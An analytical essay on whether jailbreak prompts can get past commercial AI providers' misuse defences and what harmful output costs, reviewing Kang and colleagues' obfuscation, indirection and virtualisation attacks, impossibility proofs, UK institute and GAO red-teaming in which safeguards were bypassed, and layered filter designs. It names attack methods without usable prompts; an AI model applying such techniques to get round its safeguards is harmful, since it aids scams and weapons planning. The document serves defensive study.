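# Can prompts defeat AI providers' misuse defences, and is harmful content cheap to produce through commercial APIs?

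## The two questions and the setting they come from

Large language models are programs that produce text in reply to text. The companies behind the most capable ones, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, keep the models on their own computers and sell access through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's software sends a prompt, and the provider runs the model on it and sends back the resulting text. The customer pays by the token, a piece of text about four characters long. Most customers use the API to build ordinary products, but a few want scam emails, propaganda, help breaking into computers or instructions for a weapon. Providers forbid these uses and try to block them. A jailbreak is a prompt or prompting technique that gets the model to help anyway.

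Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, treated misuse of language models as a computer security problem. In their setting, a provider hosts a model, and a user sends prompts and receives text but cannot see how the defences work. They asked whether anyone can write prompts that get past those defences, and whether a profit-seeking attacker can then use the API to produce malicious content economically. Their examples of such content were personalised scams, hate speech and fake grassroots enthusiasm ("astroturfing"). They assumed that attackers usually want profit, but allowed for exceptions such as a state trying to drown out discussion of recent events. They tested the OpenAI models available at the time and concluded that prompts can get past the defences and that attackers can probably produce malicious content economically.

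Security researchers call this arrangement black-box access. The attacker has no copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or of the filters to practise on, so every trial happens on the provider's machines, under some account. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, by contrast, can experiment with nobody watching. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of the input that an API customer can still manipulate in an attack: the standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation, the earlier turns (which the customer can invent), the results of software tools, the request itself and any follow-up. The attacker can also learn from refusals, changing the prompt and trying again.

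### One request on its way through the defences

Suppose a customer asks for an email that poses as a bank and requests a password. The prompt may first go through an input filter, a separate model that classifies prompts as acceptable or harmful. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary provider's defences in detail. In that design, the filter runs on every request, immediately rejects the harmful ones and logs the incident. Because the filter runs before the model answers, it has to predict the output from the prompt's wording, and a well-disguised request can look innocent.

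The model itself comes next. Its developer has trained it to decline harmful requests, a process called refusal training (Kang and colleagues called the result "useless generations"). The model processes the whole conversation, including any context the customer has made up, but by default it has no record of the same customer's earlier conversations. Providers have begun to change that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations, and training that makes the model more conservative with users whom OpenAI has flagged as high-risk.

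If the model does write the email, an output filter checks it. In the design by Clymer and colleagues, this filter examines the prompt and answer together, so a disguise that worked in the prompt may fail once the harmful text appears in plain language. But the filter has no information about the email's purpose. A bank's own security team might request the same email to train its staff. Anthropic makes this point about hacking tasks in its account of the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. It says the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and that the text does not include either fact.

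A provider that wants to miss very little misuse must therefore block some honest customers. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic tuned its filters strictly enough that they catch some harmless requests. The company expected the filters to trigger in under 5% of sessions, and an older model answers in Fable's place when they do. A provider could stop all misuse by refusing every request, but false refusals of harmless requests limit how strict any filter can be.

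The last layer, account enforcement, acts on the customer, mostly after the fact. Real-time filters have to be fast and cheap to run. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that slower monitors can review stored traffic afterwards with better accuracy, but they cannot block a request as it arrives. They can also examine only what privacy and retention rules let the company keep. For Fable 5, Anthropic made 30 days' retention compulsory for business customers, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Under OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if it continues past a deadline, usually seven days.

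However, the offender may be one of thousands of people using an app whose maker holds the OpenAI account. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a stable identifier for each end user. Without one, it may be unable to tell the offender from the app's other users. Where identifiers exist, OpenAI currently uses them to block people over suspicious biology or chemistry activity. The app maker is responsible for keeping a blocked person from signing up again, and no ban can take back text that the customer already has.

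The evidence is harder to interpret because the layers change over time. The hypothetical provider in Clymer and colleagues' paper retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* treats such upkeep as a separate category of defence. The layers also differ by subject. Anthropic lists fraud and scams as outside the scope of Fable's cybersecurity filters unless they involve malware or some other form of hacking, and it leaves some of the excluded topics to separate filters. So we can learn very little about the bank email from a filter's good record against questions about pathogens.

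### What counts as getting past

The weakest claim is that someone once got a harmful answer to one request. A single transcript proves it, and no number of failed attempts can disprove it, because the next one might succeed. Providers don't try to disprove it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) grants that full resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model. People can still reasonably dispute whether the answer was any real help.

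That dispute had consequences in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of the researchers' report, the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic, unable to check its users' nationality, suspended it for everyone for over two weeks. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that several could spot the same vulnerabilities and every one it tried could produce the same demonstration, so it classed the jailbreak as minor. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but comparing the results with those of weaker models is the right test, and a report that a bypass exists doesn't include that comparison.

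A much stronger claim is that one reusable method, called a universal jailbreak, works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons or hacking. Researchers define the term differently. Timm and colleagues count a method as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of test requests in at least one domain. Clymer and colleagues require a procedure that turns any question into a prompt whose answer is as good as an unrestricted model's. A method could meet the first, looser definition without meeting the second, so counts of universal jailbreaks from different teams aren't directly comparable.

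Getting answers across a whole domain can be much harder than getting one answer. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past an early version of the company's filters on the first of eight chemical-weapons questions. Four of them got past the filters on all eight.

Evidence for a universal jailbreak is a success rate over a representative set of requests, with someone checking that the answers are useful. Evidence against one is always a failure to find it within a certain number of hours or attempts, and that number matters a great deal. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would produce at least one success 63% of the time, and 300 attempts 95% of the time. OpenAI allows for this in one of its tests by counting a defence as successful only if the model resists all *n* attacks.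 But the company runs its jailbreak tests on the model without filters, so a jailbreak that works there may not work on the product.

The claim closest to an offender's situation is that the method keeps working on an ordinary account, which the provider can review and close. Kang and colleagues mentioned banning as a defence but left it out of their study. Banning is awkward to test because red-teamers (people whom a provider asks to attack its own system) find fewer jailbreaks if they keep losing their accounts. Clymer and colleagues propose using two groups. The main group of red-teamers keeps its access, but is told each time it would have lost an account and takes a penalty in hours. A separate group measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and that time sets the penalty. Experts then adjust for tricks that are illegal to try, such as, presumably, using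 somebody else's identity. To confirm the claim, a study would need to show an offender, or a good stand-in, getting useful answers week after week while losing a known number of accounts. Refuting it would require records, held by the providers, of accounts closing before their owners got much of value.

### What counts as cheap

The narrowest meaning of cost is the provider's fee for one output. Kang and colleagues estimated this fee at a cent or two at most for a scam email, and specified that this was the marginal cost once an attack already works. Anyone can check such a figure against a price list. Fable 5 launched at $50 per million output tokens, so the output for a 300-token email costs 1.5 cents even on an expensive model. The fee excludes most of what an offender has to pay for.

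The full cost includes failed attempts, lost accounts and the work of finding a jailbreak in the first place. For one usable output it comes to roughly

f/s + A/L + F/N

where f is the fee per attempt and s the share of attempts that succeed; A is the price of a new account and L the number of usable outputs it yields before the provider closes it; F is the fixed cost of getting a working jailbreak and N the number of usable outputs before the provider patches it. Take some invented figures: a fee of 1.5 cents, half the attempts succeeding, $10 accounts that last for 200 emails, and a $500 jailbreak that lasts for 50,000. The email now costs 9 cents, six times the fee. If accounts last for only 20 emails it costs 54 cents, nearly all of it for accounts. To say whether the full cost is low, then, one needs measurements of how long accounts and jailbreaks survive, and these are much harder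 to come by than prices.

The difficulty of misuse is sometimes better measured in time than in money. Clymer and colleagues measure it this way. Someone who makes Q requests per unit of time on an unguarded model needs r/Q to make r requests. With defences in place, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r), where E(r) is the time spent evading the defences. Clymer and colleagues compare this total with an estimate of how long such people are willing to keep trying. The defences succeed if most of them give up before making r requests, regardless of the fee.

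Another measure is cost relative to the offender's next best option, which might be a hired writer, a less guarded commercial model, an open-weight model or a search engine. A jailbreak that costs 9 cents an email is poor value if a free model writes an equally good one, while a jailbreak that costs thousands of dollars may be worth it if nothing else will do the job. Kang and colleagues used human labour as the comparison, a natural choice in early 2023. The comparison now has to include other models, and it changes as the alternatives improve. Anthropic's draft scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks gives the hypothetical example of one that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it. Measuring relative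 cost requires running the same task through the alternatives and comparing price and quality.

### Bulk text and rare knowledge

Scams and weapons put such different demands on a jailbreak that a result for one rarely transfers to the other.

A single scam email is worth very little, since most people who receive one ignore it. Scammers therefore depend on volume, and the full cost per message determines whether the scam is profitable. An unreliable jailbreak is good enough, because one that fails half the time only doubles the fee per usable message. Fixed costs also matter little when spread over enough messages. But the offender has to keep using the service, and each use gives the provider another chance to notice the pattern and close the account. The relevant measure for this kind of misuse is therefore the cost per message while the provider is enforcing its rules, compared with the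 cost of having a person or another model write it.

Unlike a scammer, an offender seeking dangerous technical knowledge needs it only once and can then keep it, so the fee hardly matters and closing the account afterwards comes too late. The question is whether a determined person can get a complete and correct set of instructions before giving up or being caught. Correctness matters more than it does for scams, because a novice can't tell which step is wrong. Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, an effect known as the jailbreak tax, and Anthropic took some comfort from this in 2025. There is now less reason to, because *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which tested five Claude models on biology questions, found that more capable models lose less performance when jailbroken.

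One success may not be enough, though. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and OpenAI reached a similar view about biological weapons, according to *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). If they are right, the would-be weapon maker also has to keep coming back, which gives monitoring time to work. But Anthropic acknowledges that someone might extract a good plan quickly and carry it out with no further help, and it states that its protection is lower against threats where a little guidance is enough. Clymer and colleagues likewise find their argument for the defences hard to justify where a handful of requests could do serious harm.

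## The case that prompts can always get past the defences

One view is that a persistent customer will always find a prompt that works, however the provider arranges its defences. Kang and colleagues provided experimental evidence for this view in February 2023, when ChatGPT was about ten weeks old. Mathematical proofs and professional testers' results also support it, and the testers' results are much stronger evidence than the proofs.

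### The 2023 experiment

Kang and colleagues picked five misuses of text generation: hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or other private details), scams, and product astroturfing (praise from fake customers). They wrote five scenarios for each, for a total of 25 requests. They sent each request to OpenAI's system plainly, then with each of three kinds of attack adapted from conventional computer security.

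In obfuscation, the attacker disguises wording that a filter might recognise, much as virus writers alter a program's bytes to escape antivirus software. In indirection, the attacker splits the request into pieces that look harmless on their own, and the model puts them back together. In virtualisation, the attacker sets up a fictional situation and has the model write the harmful text as part of it. An attempt counted as a success if neither the input filter nor the output filter flagged anything and the model gave a usable answer.

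| Requests that got through, out of five | No attack | Obfuscation | Indirection | Virtualisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Phishing | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Scams | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Product astroturfing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first column shows that every scam and every piece of product astroturfing got through without an attack. Kang and colleagues thought OpenAI may not have regarded those uses as malicious. Both are among the misuses with the clearest profit motive, but since neither needed a jailbreak, the experiment does not measure how hard it would have been to get scams past a provider that was trying to stop them.

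Of the 25 requests, 13 needed no attack, so the evidence about beating the defences comes from the other 12: all the hate speech, all the conspiracy theories and two phishing messages. Obfuscation and virtualisation worked on all 12 and indirection on 11. With a sample this small, an attack that worked 78% of the time would still succeed on all 12 independent requests about once in 20 experiments, and these requests weren't fully independent, because the researchers reused the same prompt template across similar ones.

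The more durable finding was that getting past the filters took little work. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, reported that this required no special expertise, and needed fewer than ten tries for each. Once they had a template for, say, a phishing email, they only had to change the topic. They also managed to write a prompt for every scam on a US government list of common scams. In one case, the filters caught a request when it used obfuscation or indirection alone, but not when it combined the two.

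Kang and colleagues reported the attacks to OpenAI, which patched its defences against many of the specific prompts, but modified versions still worked. People who hold the "always" view expect this pattern to continue forever. They may be right, but the researchers mentioned it in a footnote without figures, so we don't know how many modifications they tried or how long the new versions lasted. Patching is nearly pointless if an attacker can get a blocked prompt working again in five minutes, but if that takes a week, patching could ruin a business that earns a few cents per message.

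### Prompts as programs

Kang and colleagues argued that OpenAI's defences failed because a model that follows instructions well starts to resemble an ordinary computer program, and not merely because OpenAI had been careless. Such a model can join pieces of text, store a piece under a name, carry out steps in order and choose between steps depending on a condition. Programming languages are built from operations like these. The researchers compared the situation to return-oriented programming, an attack in which an intruder chains together fragments of instructions already in the computer's memory instead of bringing in new code. Here the fragments are the model's abilities, and the prompt chains them together.

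If a prompt is a kind of program, a filter that reads prompts has to predict what a program will do without running it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs it on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, making the prediction wrong. Most other general questions about what programs do cannot be answered by a general procedure either. For a sufficiently complicated program, the only way to learn what it does is to run it. Kang and colleagues inferred that an input filter has a limited ability to stop attacks "without first running the LLM".

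Turing's theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because it concerns programs with unlimited time and memory, whereas a commercial model has a maximum length for its input and output and always stops. Anyone can find out what a model does with a given prompt by running it, apart from some randomness. A weaker point does carry over, which is that nobody can guarantee that a filter that uses much less computation than the model will correctly predict what the model is about to write. The researchers wrote only that the analogy "suggests" a limit, and that wording seems about right to me.

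### Proofs about models and filters

Later researchers have replaced the analogy with theorems. Each depends on assumptions that matter as much as the result.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, dealt with the model itself and left filters aside. They treat a model's output as a mixture of two sources, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Training shrinks the weight of the bad source to some small number α, but not to zero. The prompt then acts as evidence about which source the text is coming from. If each sentence of the prompt is more typical of the bad source by an average factor of e^β, then after n sentences the odds in favour of the bad source are roughly

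α × e^(βn)

and the attacker needs about ln(1/α)/β sentences to make bad behaviour as likely as good. Take α as one in a million and β as 1. Fourteen sentences are enough. If further training cuts α to one in a billion, the attacker needs 21. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer has lengthened the prompt by only half.

The result holds only if training never fully removes the behaviour, a real model divides up in this way, and the two sources remain distinguishable sentence after sentence. It shows that a suitable prompt exists, but an attacker still has to find it, and a filter outside the model may detect a long and unusual prompt.

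*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that if a user can get the model to answer in a code the user can reverse, an output filter would have to block everything to guarantee that no harmful meaning gets through. The filter receives only the coded text, and any string of characters could be harmful under some code. The argument assumes that the model can encode its answer reliably and that the filter cannot decode it. The paper also describes a simpler problem, in which the user divides a forbidden project into questions that are each acceptable and assembles the answers. That user must know how to divide the project and fit the parts together, which rules out many of the novices whom providers worry about most.

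*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the filter has less computing power than the model it guards, which is usually true because a filter has to be fast and cheap to run. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it proves that there can be models for which an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from innocent ones. Roughly, the attacker hides the request behind a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve and the filter does not. The paper also finds a similar barrier for output filters in some settings, and concludes that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. But the proof shows only that such models can exist. A commercial model might fail at these puzzles, or its developer might train it to decline them.

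### What the proofs leave open

If a scammer asks a model for an email posing as a bank, the arguments above give us reason to think that some disguise will always get the request past an input filter. But the scammer needs an email that victims can read. If the model writes it in plain language, the provider can inspect it before releasing it. A theorem about predicting a program without running it doesn't prevent this, because the provider runs the model anyway. If the model encodes the email, the provider can refuse to send text that its filter can't read.

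Engineers routinely handle undecidable problems like this by building checkers that are allowed to be wrong in one direction. Some programming languages reject any program that the compiler cannot prove safe, including many that are safe, and programmers accept this. A provider can similarly block prompts and answers that it cannot show to be safe, but it would then wrongly refuse some people who send compressed data for good reasons or write in a language that the filter handles badly. How serious a problem these false refusals would be has to be measured and cannot be derived from a theorem.

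OpenAI already applies a rule of this kind to hacking. According to the system card for GPT-5.5, a model released in April 2026, ordinary users cannot get help with large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities or with chaining several exploits together, whatever their purpose. Security professionals can apply for access by verifying their identity. OpenAI's outside advisers raised the problem of false refusals, warning that many authorised kinds of vulnerability research should stay available.

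Providers can address the weak-filter result just as directly, though it is expensive, by using a filter as capable as the model or one that examines the model's internal activity. Dividing up a project is harder to defend against. If nothing is wrong with any single answer, reading each one more carefully won't help, so the provider has to connect requests that may be weeks apart or come from different accounts.

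Kang and colleagues hoped that providers would borrow another idea from computer security, where engineers often restrict what any program can do, for instance by confining it to a sealed-off part of the machine, rather than try to recognise bad programs. That could work for a model that operates software tools. It does little against scams, because the harmful product is the text, which the customer is supposed to receive. Filters also cannot distinguish a scam email from a legitimate one with the same wording.

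The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reached a similar position with a less mathematical argument. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) points out that a model learns the line between acceptable and forbidden requests from examples, so the line is always approximate and some prompts will fall on the wrong side. It argues that developers can still harden a system enough to make such prompts very difficult to find in practice. Since both sides grant that a working prompt probably exists, the important question is how long it takes to find one.

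### The UK institute's testing record

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, pose as attackers and try to get forbidden answers from new models, usually in partnership with the companies that make them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

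An unbroken two-year record of successful attacks is strong evidence that prompts can always get past the defences, but the effort required has varied widely. In the best-known comparison, AISI attacked two leading models released six months apart, asking both for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's defences using an attack that was already public, but the second model required a new attack and took more than seven hours. That is roughly a 40-fold difference, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

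The 40-fold figure compares two models with one timing each, so it is a poor guide to the general rate of progress. The gap might have been much smaller if the first provider had patched just one well-known attack. Some of the apparent progress over six months could also be a difference between companies. Xander Davies, whose team at AISI does this testing, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one provider's latest model might take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and another's about five hours. He also called attack time "a pretty rough metric".

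The subject of the request matters about as much as the date of the model. Davies described a single model on which the team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, because companies had built extra protection only against biological misuse. This explains why a developer can publish excellent safety results for a new model and people can post its toxic answers on social media within days, without either being wrong. Even within a protected subject, AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. AISI suggests that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to protect. By that reasoning, scams should be among the hardest, because so much ordinary business consists of persuasive emails.

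AISI's results don't support the program analogy's prediction that more capable models should be easier to attack because they follow instructions better and so behave more like programs. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness, and Davies noted that more capable models were slightly harder to attack. Both Davies and AISI attribute the big improvements in robustness to the money and effort that companies spent on defences such as additional filters. One exception, which fits Ball and colleagues' theorem rather well, is AISI's warning that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not.

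In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This made the earlier timings less reassuring, because a computer could now do part of the work that had taken an expert hours.

GPT-5.5 came two months later. Its safeguards against hacking combined the model's own refusal training, a fast classifier that picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower model that examined those conversations and blocked high-risk answers. OpenAI reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious hacking query that OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions in which the model used tools to carry out tasks. OpenAI then made several changes, but AISI could not check whether the final defences worked because the version OpenAI gave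 it had a configuration problem.

OpenAI got better results in other outside testers' campaigns on hacking and biology, where the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak that OpenAI had verified. However, OpenAI already knew about those attacks and could patch them, and in 2023 modified versions of patched prompts still worked.

The pattern continued over the summer. CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card for Claude Fable 5, reports that AISI jailbroke single exchanges with the model within hours and extended the attack to longer tasks within days. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which was released in July. The security firm Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing up to the launch, some of them within hours.

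Penligent points out that AISI had extensive "grey-box" access to GPT-5.6, meaning that its testers had more insight into the defences than a customer gets. An ordinary customer would presumably need longer, and might fail. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, provides some evidence for this. It reports that no attack FAR.AI ran on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in July yielded a universal jailbreak, up to an estimated cost of $14,000. The two findings are compatible, since expert testers with inside help can get past every system, while a capable team without that help can spend a fair amount of money on the best ones without finding a universal jailbreak.

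The record may become less complete. In September 2026, Kelly described reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would not give AISI access to new models (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra, but *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) measured how well the models could hack with their safeguards switched off, so it does not show whether a prompt could have got past those safeguards.

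### An audit without the companies' help

A US government audit released in November 2026 put its testers closer to an offender's position. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, four of the most widely used chatbots. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes two scenarios, chosen after discussions with experts: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The auditors randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and identified them only by letter in the results, so readers can't tell which chatbot produced which result.

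All four produced a plan, with a method and specific targets, in under 12 hours. In every case, the auditors' prompts triggered safeguards, including refusals, the removal of information and account suspensions, and the auditors got around them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance of the proposed sites and interviews with experts, and judged the information sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

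The audit supplies evidence missing from AISI's record, because it used no special access or novel attack. It also meets a stricter standard than the 2023 experiment, which counted a request as successful if nothing blocked it. But the audit covers only one scenario per chatbot, and the auditors were not looking for a universal jailbreak. The results also do not apply directly to the API, because enforcement can differ between a company's products, as OpenAI acknowledges about its own. Finally, the audit concerned bombs and electrical substations, whereas companies have concentrated their strongest defences on biological weapons.

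GAO also grants that the information was not new. The chatbots added speed by assembling it into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months. The estimated time saving is harder to assess than the bypasses, because it depends on what a person could have done in the same 12 hours with a search engine or a model that has no safeguards.

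## The case that layered defences can stop most attackers

The companies with the strongest defences expect some prompts to get through, and claim only that finding one takes more time, skill and money than most offenders have. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from June 2026, says the company wants every jailbreak to be either narrow, unlocking very little, or very expensive to produce, and wants monitoring to catch the successful ones quickly. The statement also predicts that people will eventually find universal jailbreaks. OpenAI thinks some probably exist for any model of this kind, and tries to make the search for them long and laborious.

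The claim that layered defences can stop most attackers could still be true after a single successful jailbreak. It would be false if people of ordinary skill kept finding broad jailbreaks quickly, or if the defences that stopped those people also blocked so many honest customers that no company could keep using them.

### From written rules to a filter

The most detailed published account of such a defence is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The defence starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what a filter should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. Without the permitted list, the filter would block far too many innocent questions about chemicals.

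A language model with no refusal training then writes prompts and answers for every category on both lists. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and wraps them in known jailbreaks, so that the training data contains the same forbidden request in many forms. Another model generates new attacks. The researchers add a lot of harmless text and train an input filter and an output filter on the combined data.

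After every token, the output filter scores whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. Customers can therefore read an answer as the model writes it. When a new danger appears, the company can edit the list and generate new training data without waiting to collect real examples of misuse.

### Paying people to break it

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (cash rewards for reporting security flaws). They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for one method that would extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Unlike a real attacker with no expertise, participants knew how the system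 was built and, after a first submission, learned which of their answers had passed.

The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, by the researchers' estimate, and submitted 113 reports. No report passed on all ten questions. One appeared to, but only because a software error let up to 128 tokens through after the output filter had flagged the answer. The researchers reasonably didn't count this as a failure of the filter, but an attacker could still have exploited the error.

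On a sample of the participants' prompts, a model with no safeguards gave harmful answers 16% of the time. Refusal training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input filter cut it to 2%, and then adding the output filter cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because many participants had reworded the questions until the answers were no longer very harmful.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. The researchers then built a lighter version that covered only chemical weapons and refused far less. They tested this version with automated attacks, so the 3,000 hours of human effort don't show how well it works. In Anthropic's later public challenge, a few people got past an early version of the company's filters on every question.

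### The 2026 redesign

Further testing found two kinds of attack that beat the original pair of filters. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a request through harmless-looking material. In the other, the model answers in coded language, which an output filter cannot interpret without the prompt. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single filter that examines the prompt and the answer together.

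This increased the computation needed for filtering by half. To reduce it, they added a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes. The probe therefore needs almost no extra computation. It checks all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger filter. The system then combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything, to count how many requests it would have refused.

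| | 2025 prototype | 2025 lighter version | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | Over 3,000 hours | Automated attacks instead | About 1,736 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | None among the automated attacks | None |
| Attack success rate without filters | 14% | 86% | No comparable figure |
| Attack success rate with filters | 0.5% | Under 5% | 1.4% with an internal probe alone |
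| Ordinary traffic refused | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than before | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | Higher than the lighter version | 23.7% | Probably under 1% |

The attack success rates come from different sets of attacks, so they don't show which system is strongest. The last figure for computing use is an estimate. Cunningham and colleagues report that the 2026 system needs 3.5% of the computing used by the previous generation of filters, and 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

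The gain in robustness is less certain than the savings in computing and refusals, which are large and fairly easy to measure. Participants found one serious flaw, meaning an attack that worked on more than five of the eight questions, in about 198,000 attempts on the 2026 system. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. At that older rate, 198,000 attempts would find between three and four flaws on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

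Cunningham and colleagues also tested two intermediate designs. Across all three newer systems, participants found eight serious flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. This is better evidence that examining the prompt and answer together helps, although Anthropic changed some questions and rewards between rounds.

Bounty participants also took longer to break the first of the combined filters, finding one universal jailbreak after 100 hours' work, compared with four for the older filters after an average of 27 hours each. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate designs, though they needed automated tools and substantial effort. That fits the UK institute's record of breaking every system it has tested. The bounty results are evidence about skilled people working for a prize of thousands of dollars, a group that probably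 includes most would-be offenders but not the best-funded ones.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI uses a similar design and says that no single safeguard is sufficient against determined misuse. The first layer of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is refusal training. In higher-risk uses, classifiers then examine the model's internal activity, much as Anthropic's probe does. If they detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses its output while a separate check decides whether to block it. All conversations also go through updated versions of the fast classifier and slower monitor used for GPT-5.5, which cover biology, chemistry and hacking. The remaining layers are account enforcement and identity checks for specialists.

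OpenAI reports a large improvement in the refusal layer. On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts for severe biological misuse, GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2%, compared with 10.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For hacking, refusals rose from 59% to 91.5%. OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models' scores look unusually bad. But half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so it is less likely that the new model had only learned to recognise one attacker's prompts.

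Tests of the whole system better reflect what a customer would face. Four private security companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for seriousness. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that obtained help with writing exploits, and the company took steps to block them. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, separately tested requests that it believed a model should refuse. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The answers it gave to the rest may have varied widely in how dangerous they were.

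### When layers multiply and when they don't

Suppose a provider has three layers, which miss 10%, 10% and 20% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 0.2%

None of these layers is especially good, but together they stop 499 attacks in 500. Sharma and colleagues call this the "swiss-cheese" model because the layers' weaknesses, like the holes in slices of cheese, rarely line up.

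But one prompt may defeat several layers for the same reason. For example, 5% of attacks might use an obscure code that the main model can read but none of the defences can. Suppose the layers miss other attacks independently of one another, and their overall miss rates are still 10%, 10% and 20%. Just over 5% of attacks would then get through, about 25 times as many as if the layers missed all attacks independently, even though each layer would score the same when tested alone.

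The share of attacks that get past every layer is the first layer's miss rate times the second layer's miss rate on attacks that have already got past the first, and so on. The results from Sharma and colleagues' prototype include these rates. Refusal training let through about seven-eighths of the attacks that worked on an unguarded model. The input filter missed one-seventh of those, and the output filter missed a quarter of what remained. The output filter's miss rate might be much lower across all attacks, since the ones that reach it have already got past another filter trained in much the same way.

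Providers can try to make layers fail for different reasons. OpenAI trains its biological refusals separately from its classifiers for this purpose. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the scores of a probe and an external filter agreed less than those of two external filters. Combining the probe with an external filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two external filters. Still, all these filters were trained on the same kind of data. If the constitution omits a dangerous topic, every filter trained on it is likely to have the same gap.

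Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in their tests of two models with many layers of safeguards. They compare multiple safeguards to an aircraft that can land with one engine out. Unlike an engine failure, an attacker can keep trying, so a 0.2% chance of success per attempt may be enough unless the provider closes the account first. The 0.2% no longer applies once someone has found a reusable jailbreak, because they will send the prompt that works rather than a random one.

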